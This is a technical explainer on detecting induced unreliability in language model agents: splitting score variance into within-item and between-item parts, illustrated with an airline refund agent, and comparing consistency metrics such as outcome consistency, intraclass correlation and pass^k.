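# Measuring whether an intervention makes a language model less consistent while its average score stays the same

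## Repeated answers, decoding and the question being asked

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and generates a continuation. Developers test a model with an evaluation, which is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and they usually publish only the average score. But the same model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. A change to the model, or to how people use it, can make its answers vary more between attempts without changing the average score. Detecting this requires measuring something other than the average.

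Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the hypothetical example of an airline's customer-service agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools, here to look up orders and issue refunds. Given the same refund request five times under the same policy, the agent approves it three times and denies it twice. Rabanser and colleagues also ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, one that simulates customer service and one that sets general assistant work such as web research. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some of the five runs.

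Standard evaluation practice is poorly suited to detecting a loss of consistency. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review, notes that evaluation pipelines often treat language models as deterministic functions, which makes one answer per question seem enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) describes a related flaw in the statistical tools that evaluators use to judge whether a result would repeat, which is that nearly all of them account for variation between questions but not between answers to the same question.

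### How a model turns probabilities into text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the answer is complete.

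Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that deliberate randomness enters at the decoder. The same model can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, or sampled decoding, which draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities. With sampled decoding, a token with a probability of 0.2 comes out about one time in five.

Temperature is the setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

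q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores and concentrates the probability on the leading token. A high temperature shrinks them and gives the lower-ranked tokens more of a chance. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a refund agent with four possible next moves, each of which they treat as a single token for simplicity, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

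| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the options, so greedy decoding chooses to look up the order in every row. Sampled decoding chooses something else about one time in eight at temperature 0.5 and more than half the time at temperature 2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding. A decoder can also discard unlikely tokens before it samples, keeping either a set number of the most probable ones (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p).

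A single different token can have large effects because every token becomes part of the input for the next step. In a conversation, it may only change the phrasing, but an agent's text goes to other software as an instruction. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are nearly the same as text but return different data, and the agent continues from whatever data it receives.

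Sampled decoding normally uses an algorithm to generate its random numbers. The algorithm produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed (a number that sets its initial state), so a sampled answer will repeat exactly if the model, input, software and numerical conditions also match. Five attempts with the same seed may therefore produce the same answer five times, which does not show how much the answers vary.

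Greedy decoding has the opposite problem: it does not guarantee identical answers. Providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Since the hardware rounds as it goes, the raw scores can come out very slightly different. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to swap them, and the rest of the text can diverge from there. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so for those models deliberate sampling cannot explain the inconsistency they found. (Some of their tasks involved browsing the web, and changes in the web pages themselves may have contributed.)

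### Items, samples and interventions

An item is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. A sample is one complete answer to an item, generated afresh with everything else held fixed. For an agent, a complete answer is the whole run, including every tool call, until the agent stops. Five attempts at the refund request are five samples, whereas in statistics they would usually be called one sample of five observations. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and a sample a "trial". *New Report* (2026), which introduces the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistical guidance for AI evaluations, uses "items" and "trials per item".

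Repeated attempts at the same request are comparable only if everything else stays fixed, which is hard to ensure. If the airline's refund window closes between the second attempt and the third, the agent faces a different case, and a denial may be the right answer. Live databases, the clock, retrieved documents and the agent's memory of earlier conversations can also change between attempts. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend that testers freeze the environment or replay recorded responses from the tools.

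The item success rate, written p, is the probability that one sample on a given item is marked correct. It depends on the item, the model and the settings together. Anthropic's guide notes that each task has its own rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. The same change in settings can lower p on one item and raise it on another. In the four-move example, if looking up the order is the only correct move and nothing can go wrong afterwards, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers p from 0.637 to 0.453. If escalation is the correct move instead, p rises from 0.202 to 0.255.

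For an answer of realistic length, p is the total probability of all the token sequences that the scoring rule accepts. Evaluators can't add these up directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. They instead estimate p as the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. If the airline's customer was entitled to the refund, three approvals in five attempts give an estimate of 0.6. This estimate is rough, because an agent whose true rate is 0.8 will get exactly three of five correct about 20% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.4 will do so about 23% of the time.

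An intervention is any change to the model, its input or its settings whose effect someone wants to test. Examples include rewriting the standing instructions at the top of a prompt, spreading a request over several turns of conversation, and changing the temperature. Other interventions change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues its training on a narrower set of examples, and compression reduces the memory or computation it needs, for instance by storing its internal numbers less precisely. Researchers can also add a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs.

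### Stating the question exactly

Did the intervention raise the spread of scores within items while the mean over items stayed put?

Rabanser and colleagues contrast two agents that both average 60%. One succeeds every time on a fixed 60% of its tasks and fails every time on the rest. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will fail. An intervention that turned the first agent into the second would leave the average unchanged, but an airline using the agent would face a different problem. This change is an example of induced unreliability, which is a rise in within-item variance (the variance of scores across repeated samples of one item, averaged over items) caused by an intervention that leaves the mean over items unchanged.

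Equal averages with unequal consistency occur in real data. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. NIST used a statistical model to separate variation within questions from variation between them, and found that results on individual table questions were more consistent than results on individual logic questions. The comparison involved no intervention, so it doesn't show what causes the pattern.

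Answering the question requires evidence both that scores vary more and that their average has stayed the same. An intervention that lowered the success rate on every item from 0.95 to 0.6 would also make scores vary more, but the drop in the average would already reveal the harm. Spread is measured in scores, so two refund approvals that are worded differently but receive the same score don't add to it. Low spread alone doesn't indicate quality, since an agent that wrongly denies a refund on all five attempts is perfectly consistent.

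People use the word "unreliable" for several other things, which need different experiments:

- Sensitivity to rewording is a difference between answers to two phrasings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and a model can show it even if it answers each phrasing the same way every time.
- An intervention's effect can differ from item to item, for example when a new prompt fixes the refund requests and breaks the baggage claims, without any item's answers becoming less repeatable.
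- Differences between training runs arise when developers train a model twice by the same recipe, with different random starting points, and obtain two models that disagree with each other although each may be consistent on its own.

Sampling the same model repeatedly on each item, before and after the intervention, distinguishes these from induced unreliability. They still overlap in one way when answers are scored right or wrong. If within-item variance rises while the mean stays the same, some items must get better and others worse, because success rates have to move away from 0 and 1, some rising and others falling. The difference from the baggage-claims case is that the items end up at intermediate success rates, such as 0.5, rather than at 0 or 1.

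### When spread does harm and when people want it

When an airline's customer service agent is inconsistent, one passenger may receive a refund while another in the same circumstances does not. This exposes the airline to reputational damage and possibly, as Rabanser and colleagues note, to legal liability. Consistent failures are easier to manage, because the company can find out which type of request the agent always mishandles and pass those requests to its staff. It can't do this if the failures fall on different requests each time.

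How much inconsistency matters depends largely on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. A programmer reads an assistant's suggestions and can reject them, so inconsistency is mostly an annoyance. A customer-service chatbot or an unattended workflow has no such check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

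For brainstorming, variety is preferable to consistency. A tool that produced the same list of ideas every time would score very well on consistency but be of little use. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* attributes the creative power of language models to random generation. Users who want more variety can raise the temperature, which makes the output somewhat less consistent.

Variation is also useful where failures are easy to discard. Anthropic's guide distinguishes customer-facing agents, whose users expect the right behaviour every time, from tools for which one success among several attempts is enough. A programmer with a dependable automatic test can ask for four solutions and keep one that passes. If attempts are independent and an item has a success rate of 0.5, at least one of the four will be correct about 94% of the time, but all four will be correct only about 6% of the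 time. An intervention that raised an item's success rate from zero to 0.3 would give this programmer a correct solution within four attempts about three times in four. That could be worthwhile even if losses on other items left the average unchanged.

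## Why an average score can miss a loss of consistency

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in consistency. An evaluator can see the difference by splitting the variance in scores into within-item and between-item parts.

### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Suppose an evaluator picks an item at random, takes one sample and records its score, s. Let p be the model's average score on that item and m its average over all items. The distance between the score and the overall mean then has two parts:

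s − m = (s − p) + (p − m)

The term s − p is how far this answer landed from the model's usual score on the item. The term p − m is how far the item itself lies from the average item. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(s − p)(p − m). On any one item p − m is constant and s − p averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. This leaves the law of total variance:

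total variance = W + B

W is the within-item variance, and B is the between-item variance, meaning the variance of the items' means. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them prediction variance and data variance, while *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls them the mean conditional variance and the variance of the conditional mean.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a sample on an item with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so W is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. An answer to a randomly chosen item is correct with probability m, so the total variance is m(1 − m), which depends only on the mean. If an intervention leaves the mean unchanged, any rise in W is matched by an equal fall in B, and B falls when success rates move from near 0 and 1 toward the middle.

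On a single right-or-wrong item with success rate p, the mean score is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance can't change while the mean stays the same. An item with a success rate of 0.95, for example, becomes less consistent only if that rate drops. The mean that stays the same must therefore be the mean over items.

With graded scores, total variance is still W + B, but the mean no longer determines it, so W can rise without any fall in B. For example, a model could score 0.5 on an item every time, and after an intervention score 0 on half its attempts and 1 on the other half. The item's mean would stay at 0.5 while its variance rose from 0 to 0.25. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, gives a real example of large swings between runs. One model's score on a task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the testers reset the software to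 the same state each time.

### A worked example

Suppose the airline tests its customer-service agent on 100 requests and scores each answer right or wrong. Eighty of the requests are routine, and the agent answers each one correctly 95% of the time. The other 20 are unusual, and it answers each one correctly 5% of the time. The airline then rewrites the agent's standing instructions. The success rate falls to 85% on the routine requests and rises to 45% on the unusual ones.

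| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of the 80 routine requests | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Success rate on each of the 20 unusual requests | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Within-item variance, W | 0.0475 | 0.1515 |
| Between-item variance, B | 0.1296 | 0.0256 |
| Total variance, W + B | 0.1771 | 0.1771 |
| Chance that five attempts at a random request all succeed | 62% | 36% |

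The mean is the same, but W has more than tripled. Before the change, most failures were on unusual requests, which the airline could pass to its staff. Afterwards, the agent also fails unpredictably on about one in seven routine requests.

Changing the temperature can also shift variance between W and B while the mean stays the same. Miller considers a hypothetical true-or-false test where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, so the within-item variance W is 1/6 and the between-item variance B is 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero and B rises to 1/4, while the mean stays at one half. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 would reverse these changes and make the model less consistent. Wang found a similar shift in real data from CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about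 computer code. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the variance was between items at temperature 0.2 and within items at 0.8, with about the same total.

The change in the airline example is large compared with published measurements. W accounts for 27% of the total variance before the new instructions and 86% after them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that W made up between 5% and 41% of the total across several models on a coding benchmark. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which tested 432 combinations of conditions five times each, found that differences between runs accounted for a higher share, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. Interventions with an effect as large as the airline's may be rare, but given these figures, an intervention could still raise or lower W's share by a smaller amount.

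### What one answer per item can't show

Most researchers run an agent exactly once on each task and report the fraction that succeeded, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). If the airline did this, it would expect about 77 correct answers both before and after the change. It might also calculate an error bar. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller gives the usual standard error as

√(m(1 − m) / N)

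where N is the number of items. With a mean of 0.77 and 100 items, this is 4.2 percentage points in both cases.

The error bar is correct, but it answers a different question. It estimates how much the score might change if the airline drew a fresh set of 100 requests as well as fresh answers, so it combines W and B, and their sum has not changed. (With graded scores the error bar could widen, but a single answer per item still wouldn't show whether W or B was responsible.)

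Adding more items doesn't solve this. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, considers right-or-wrong items drawn at random from a larger population, with J samples taken on each. If p is an item's success rate, the counts of correct answers determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^J, but in general nothing beyond that. W equals the average of p minus the average of p², so measuring it takes at least two samples per item. With one answer to each of a million items, the airline would know the mean very precisely, but W could be anything from zero (77% of the items always right and the rest always wrong) to 0.1771 (every item with a success rate of 0.77).

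The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains the same limit for individual items. With only one answer to an item, the estimated success rate is either 0 or 1, so a lucky guess looks the same as an item the model is good at. An airline that already knew which requests were unusual could get around this limit, because correct answers would fall from about 76 to 68 on the routine requests and rise from about 1 to 9 on the unusual ones. In practice, though, it would probably have learned which requests are hard for the agent by repeating them.

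### What repeated runs show

Running the whole evaluation several times does reveal the change. Every run uses the same items, so only W makes the overall score vary between runs. Wang shows that the variance of this score is W/N if the random draws on different items are independent. In the airline example, the square root of this variance, the standard deviation, rises from 2.2 points to 3.9.

A few overall scores give only a rough estimate of this spread. With five runs before the change and five after it, the less consistent agent would show the smaller spread about one time in seven. The airline can get a much better estimate from the same ten runs by calculating the variance on each item and then averaging. Its estimates of W would typically be off by about 0.01, much less than the rise from 0.0475 to 0.1515. In Wang's simulation of 100 items, each with a success rate of 0.5 and five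 samples, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual items.

The overall score can also vary little between runs while results on individual items change, because independent ups and downs largely cancel in the average. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, repeated one configuration five times. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. The evaluators deliberately chose a mid-range model that was inconsistent enough to expose this variation, so the share of cases with mixed results may be lower for other models.

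*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software run faster, shows a similar gap. Across eight agents with three runs per task, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

### Spreading and reshuffling

The new instructions moved the airline's success rates toward the middle. This can be called spreading, because the scores on each item become more spread out. An intervention can also reshuffle success rates, so that items swap rates but the overall collection of rates stays the same. If 20 of the routine requests fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and the 20 unusual ones rose from 0.05 to 0.95, there would still be 80 items at 0.95 and 20 at 0.05. The mean, W, B and the 62% chance of five successes in a row would not change.

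The airline would send the wrong requests to its staff until it found the agent's new weak spots, but the agent would be no less repeatable than before.

Comparing one answer per item before and after the change would not distinguish reshuffling from spreading. About 42 of the 100 items would switch between right and wrong under reshuffling and about 24 under spreading, compared with about 10 if nothing had changed. A count of changed answers would therefore make reshuffling look like the greater loss of consistency, even though reshuffling leaves W unchanged. Real interventions may do some of both, so the comparison needs repeated samples.

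### What majority voting recovers

If an agent's answers vary, a developer can sample several and keep the most common one, a method called majority voting. Suppose the airline's agent can only approve or deny each request. Liu shows that adding votes makes the likelier answer on an item even more likely to be chosen. Voting therefore raises the success rate on items where it starts above one half and lowers it on items where it starts below.

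| Votes per request | Routine requests, after | Unusual requests, after | Average, after | Average, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 86% | 80% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 37% | 87% | 80% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 16% | 83% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Five votes are enough to make the agent dependable again on the 80 routine requests, but the outcome on the 20 unusual ones is still close to a coin toss. A very large number of votes would make the agent consistent on those requests too, but its answers would be wrong.

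With a moderate number of votes, the agent scores higher after the change than before it. That many votes is enough to correct the errors on routine requests but too few to eliminate the occasional successes on unusual ones. The agent is still less consistent than it was. With five votes per request, W would be 0.069 after the change and about 0.001 before it, and the 20 unusual requests would account for about 70% of the 0.069.

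The average can also rise and then fall outside worked examples. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that extra votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones, so overall performance could go up and then down. The average score also doesn't predict how extra votes will change the results. Liu constructs five sets of success rates that all give 75% with one vote. As votes increase, the results stay flat, rise, fall or change direction, depending on the set.

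Voting would work better on the 20 unusual requests if the wrong answers differed from one another. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) notes that, when there are many possible answers, voting selects the most likely one, even if it doesn't have a majority. If the right action had a probability of 0.45 and two wrong actions had 0.30 and 0.25, enough votes would select the right one almost every time. Even then, the airline would have to pay for several answers to each request, and the agent would have to wait for the vote before issuing any refund.

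### Whether capable models are consistent anyway

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring consistency separately is redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be consistent. A model that is always right is always consistent. The variance formula supports the objection near perfect accuracy, because the within-item variance W can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%. Wang also found that the per-item success rates of more accurate models tend to cluster more at 0 and 1, which leaves less variance within items.

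Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. They consider current models far from that limit on realistic agent tasks, and expect this to continue as researchers design harder benchmarks. Even at 90% accuracy, an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks will succeed five times out of five on 90% of them, while one with a success rate of 0.9 on every task will do so on only 59%. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 99% and 95%. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

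The objection looks strongest in the results of *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. OpenAI's Astra model averaged about 91% over five runs of 50 tasks. It earned full credit on 42 tasks every time and on six tasks never, which left only two with mixed results. (The testers changed each task's random seed between runs, so the attempts may not have been strictly identical.)

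Yet the same benchmark also includes five runs with a faster input and output mode. The number of attempts that earned full credit barely changed, from 218 out of 250 to 217, but the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five. When only full credit counts as success, W rose from about 0.008 to 0.020. Both values are small, and the three extra mixed tasks could easily be due to chance. But even for a model this accurate, the average would not have shown whether consistency had changed.

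## Choosing a measure of spread within an item

After repeating each request several times, the airline needs a number that summarises how much the results vary. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can give opposite rankings of the same two agents. Most also have a version that is wrong on average when each item has only a few samples. In the formulas below, K is the number of samples on an item, c is the number of correct ones, and p̂ = c/K is the observed success rate.

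### Within-item variance

The obvious way to estimate the variance of a right-or-wrong item is to put p̂ in place of p, which gives p̂(1 − p̂). Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. It is too small on average, because p̂ is the centre of the same samples whose spread it helps to measure, and samples lie closer to their own centre than to the true rate. Its average value is

(K − 1)/K × p(1 − p)

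so multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. For the agent that approved a refund on three of five attempts, the plug-in estimate is 0.24 and the corrected one is 0.30. With five samples of every airline request, the plug-in would average 0.038 before the new instructions and 0.121 after them, while the true values of W are 0.0475 and 0.1515.

Wang points out that averaging over more items doesn't reduce the error, because the uncorrected estimate of within-item variance is biased low on every item. The missing variance is counted as variance between items instead. Random variation in the samples spreads the observed item means further apart than the true means, so their variance is B + W/K instead of B, where B is the true variance between items, W is the variance within items and K is the number of samples per item. Wang tested the correction on 500 maths problems with five samples each.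 Without it, the estimated between-item variance of the difference between two models had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

If the airline takes the same number of samples before and after the change, the bias shrinks both values of W by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Unequal numbers distort the ratio. With three samples before and ten after, the plug-in estimate would rise by 35% even if the agent hadn't changed.

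The corrected estimate also has a simple meaning. K samples form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and c(K − c) of those pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. The share of pairs that disagree is therefore

2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

which is exactly twice the corrected variance. In the refund case, six of the ten pairs disagree, and half of 0.6 is 0.30. Across the airline's test, two attempts at the same request disagree 9.5% of the time before the change and 30.3% of the time after it. Wang derives the general form of this relation, that the difference between two scores from one model on one item has an average variance of 2W. It holds for graded scores as well, where W is half the average squared difference between two samples.

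W is the natural default because the definition of induced unreliability refers to it. Its main weakness is that, as an average, it hides how inconsistency is distributed across items. A value of 0.05 could come from an agent that succeeds about 95% of the time on every item, or from one that is perfectly consistent on four fifths of the items and succeeds half the time on the rest. An evaluator who reports W should also look at the individual items. With graded scores, W depends on the scale, and because it squares the differences, a few large swings can outweigh many small ones.

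### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics of agent reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness compares accuracy with and without disturbances such as failed tools or reworded prompts, predictability concerns an agent's stated confidence, and safety covers rule violations and the severity of harm. Only the consistency group deals with repeated runs under the same conditions. Its measure for right-or-wrong results, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

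(2p̂ − 1)²

This is the same as 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂). The formula divides an item's variance by 0.25, the largest variance a right-or-wrong item can have, and subtracts the result from 1. An item with the same result on every run scores 1, and an item with a true success rate of one half should score 0.

In the airline example, the true values are 0.81 before the change and 0.394 after it. The formula makes agents look too consistent because it uses the plug-in variance, which is biased downward, as described above. With five runs, it gives about 0.85 and 0.52 on average, which understates the fall by a fifth. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 with five runs. Replacing p̂(1 − p̂) with the corrected variance makes the score correct on average, although single tasks can then score slightly below zero.

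Rabanser and colleagues have already corrected the formula once. In their acknowledgements, they thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, but don't say what it was. The formula in the February 2026 preprint does have a flaw. It divides each task's sample variance by that task's p̂(1 − p̂), and for right-or-wrong results these two quantities differ only by the factor K/(K − 1). Every task with mixed results therefore receives the same score, −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 with five runs. Four successes out of five would count the same as three out of five, and the score is outside the range of 0 to 1 that the preprint gives for all its metrics. Comparing published outcome consistency scores therefore requires knowing which version of the formula produced them.

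A scale from 0 to 1 is convenient but easy to misread. An item on which the agent succeeds 85% of the time scores only 0.49. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one still depends on it. Because W can't exceed m(1 − m), outcome consistency can't fall below (2m − 1)². An agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. This makes comparisons between agents of different ability hard to interpret, but it isn't a problem when the mean stays the same.

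### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrow a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. The intraclass correlation is

B / (W + B)

or the share of the total variance that lies between items. It equals 1 if every item gives the same result every time and the items differ from each other. In the airline example it falls from 0.73 to 0.14. Mustahsan and colleagues use a guideline that rates values of 0.75 and above as good, values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and lower values as poor.

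With right-or-wrong scores, the total variance is m(1 − m), so the intraclass correlation equals 1 − W/(m(1 − m)). If the items and their mean stay the same, the intraclass correlation falls only when W rises, and outcome consistency falls too. The choice between the three measures then affects only how the result is presented. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate their measure with two agents that both score 73% but have intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. These correspond to W values of about 0.07 and 0.14.

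The intraclass correlation becomes misleading when the mix of items changes. Suppose the airline replaced 30 of its 80 routine requests with unusual ones, making 50 of each. The original agent would behave exactly as before on both kinds, and W would still be 0.0475, but its intraclass correlation would rise from 0.73 to 0.81. If the airline tested only routine requests, the agent would succeed 95% of the time on every request, so B and the intraclass correlation would both be zero. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can mean either an inconsistent agent or a test without enough variation in difficulty.

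A change in the mean causes a similar problem, as Mustahsan and colleagues' own results show. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions in GAIA, a test of general assistant work. On the 26 questions at the hardest of GAIA's three levels, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as a dramatic improvement in consistency as well as accuracy, but the between-item variances they report imply that W was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied roughly twice as much. GPT-4o failed so often that its results had little room to vary, and the intraclass correlation doubled only because the variance between questions grew about eightfold.

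The two measures agree on FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. On 50 randomly chosen questions, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77% against 64%) but had a lower intraclass correlation (0.50 against 0.74). The implied W is about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was less consistent by either measure. Some of this variation may not come from the models' answers. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow search could turn a success into a failure. They also used another language model as the judge without checking how consistently it scored. They recommend reporting W with the intraclass correlation, which would have shown the contrast on GAIA.

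Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates also fall as the number of trials grows. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.686 with two trials per question, 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and advise running more trials until the value settles. A simpler explanation is that they estimate B from the observed item means without subtracting W/K. Adding W/K back to the 64-trial figures predicts 0.685 for two trials and 0.659 for four, both within 0.001 of the reported values. Subtracting W/K removes the bias without extra trials. In the airline example with five samples, the uncorrected estimate would be about 0.75 before the change and 0.27 after it, and the second figure is nearly double the true value.

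The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab uses a similar formula but defines "reliability" differently, as the share of variance that lies between models. This share indicates how dependably a benchmark distinguishes one model from another. A long benchmark can distinguish models well even if every model is inconsistent, because the random variation largely averages out.

### The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles

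Another measure comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a study of conversations in which the user reveals the task piece by piece. The researchers ran each instruction ten times, scored each run from 0 to 100, and defined unreliability as

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They calculated U for each instruction and then averaged the results. They also reported the 90th percentile on its own, calling it "aptitude", as an estimate of what the model can do on a good run. The two numbers together help readers tell whether a drop in the average comes from worse good runs or from a wider gap between good and bad runs.

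The gap works best with graded scores, where it has the same units as the score and a few extreme runs can't dominate it. Two of the study's six tasks, writing captions and writing summaries, had graded scores. The other four were scored right or wrong, which the researchers converted to 100 and 0. The gap works less well on these scores because it jumps sharply and then stays flat as failures increase. With ten runs and linear interpolation, a common software default, the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. One failure in ten puts it at 90 and gives a gap of 10. Two failures put it at 0 and give a gap of 100, which stays the same up to eight failures, so an item that fails twice in ten runs looks as erratic as one that fails five times.

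In the airline example, the average gap would rise from about 12 to about 59 with ten runs, and from about 14 to about 48 with five. If the airline could run each request indefinitely, the gap would go from 0 to 100, because a failure rate of 5% falls entirely below the 10th percentile and one of 15% doesn't. The gap rises in all three cases, as it should, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the number of runs. Given enough runs, the same cutoff means that an intervention that moved success rates from 0.91 to 0.89 could change the gap a lot, while one that moved them from 0.85 to 0.5 wouldn't change it at all.

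The number of runs also matters when comparing studies. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the same measure to systems that look up documents before answering, used five simulations and described its values as descriptive estimates. If scores were right or wrong, one failure in five runs would produce a gap of 60, compared with 10 for one failure in ten. The study used graded scores, so a single failure probably changes its gap by less. Even with graded scores and many runs, the gap ignores the worst tenth of outcomes. An agent that usually handled refunds normally but issued an enormous refund once in every 20 attempts could have a gap of zero.

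### All attempts or at least one

Two other measures ask directly what happens when someone makes k attempts at an item. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k

and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the standard estimator of pass@k to earlier work on code-writing models. An evaluator calculates either measure for each item and then averages over items. In the airline example, less consistent results lower pass^5 from 62% to 36%, because fewer requests succeed every time, and raise pass@5 from 85% to 99%, because fewer requests fail every time.

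Both measures are easy to understand, and pass^k suits customer-facing agents while pass@k suits programmers who can keep one working solution. But both combine the level of success with its spread. A pass^5 of 36% could come from a perfectly consistent agent that always succeeds on 36% of items and never on the rest, or from one that succeeds about 81% of the time on every item. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the share of tasks that succeed on all n runs as a direct measure of reliability, but also reports the average success rate, which helps to distinguish these cases.

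With two attempts, level and spread separate exactly. Averaged over right-or-wrong items,

pass^2 = m − W and pass@2 = m + W

For the airline, pass^2 falls from 72.3% to 61.9% and pass@2 rises from 81.8% to 92.2%, while their midpoint stays at 77%. The difference between pass@2 and pass^2 is 2W, which is again the share of disagreeing pairs.

For larger k, pass^k depends on more than the mean and W. If one set of items has a success rate of 0.5 on half the items and 0.9 on the other half, and a second set has 0.3 on one fifth and 0.8 on the rest, both have a mean of 0.7 and a W of 0.17. But pass^10 is about 17% for the first set and 9% for the second. A drop in pass^10 with an unchanged mean therefore doesn't prove that W has risen. Values for different k aren't comparable either, since pass^k falls as k grows for any item that sometimes fails.

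Estimating these measures requires some care. The plug-in version of pass^k is (c/K)^k, and Milletarì and Kundu show that it is too high on average for k above 1. It amounts to drawing k results from the observed ones and putting each back before the next draw, so the same success can count several times. The unbiased estimator counts sets of k different samples:

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

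where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k). For three approvals in five attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 is about 8%, but the unbiased estimate is zero because there is only one set of five attempts and it contains failures. An estimate of zero on one item doesn't prove that the true chance is zero; the estimator is right on average over many evaluations. With five samples of each airline request, the plug-in version would average about 67% before the change and 48% after it. It would show a fall of 19 points where the true fall is 26.

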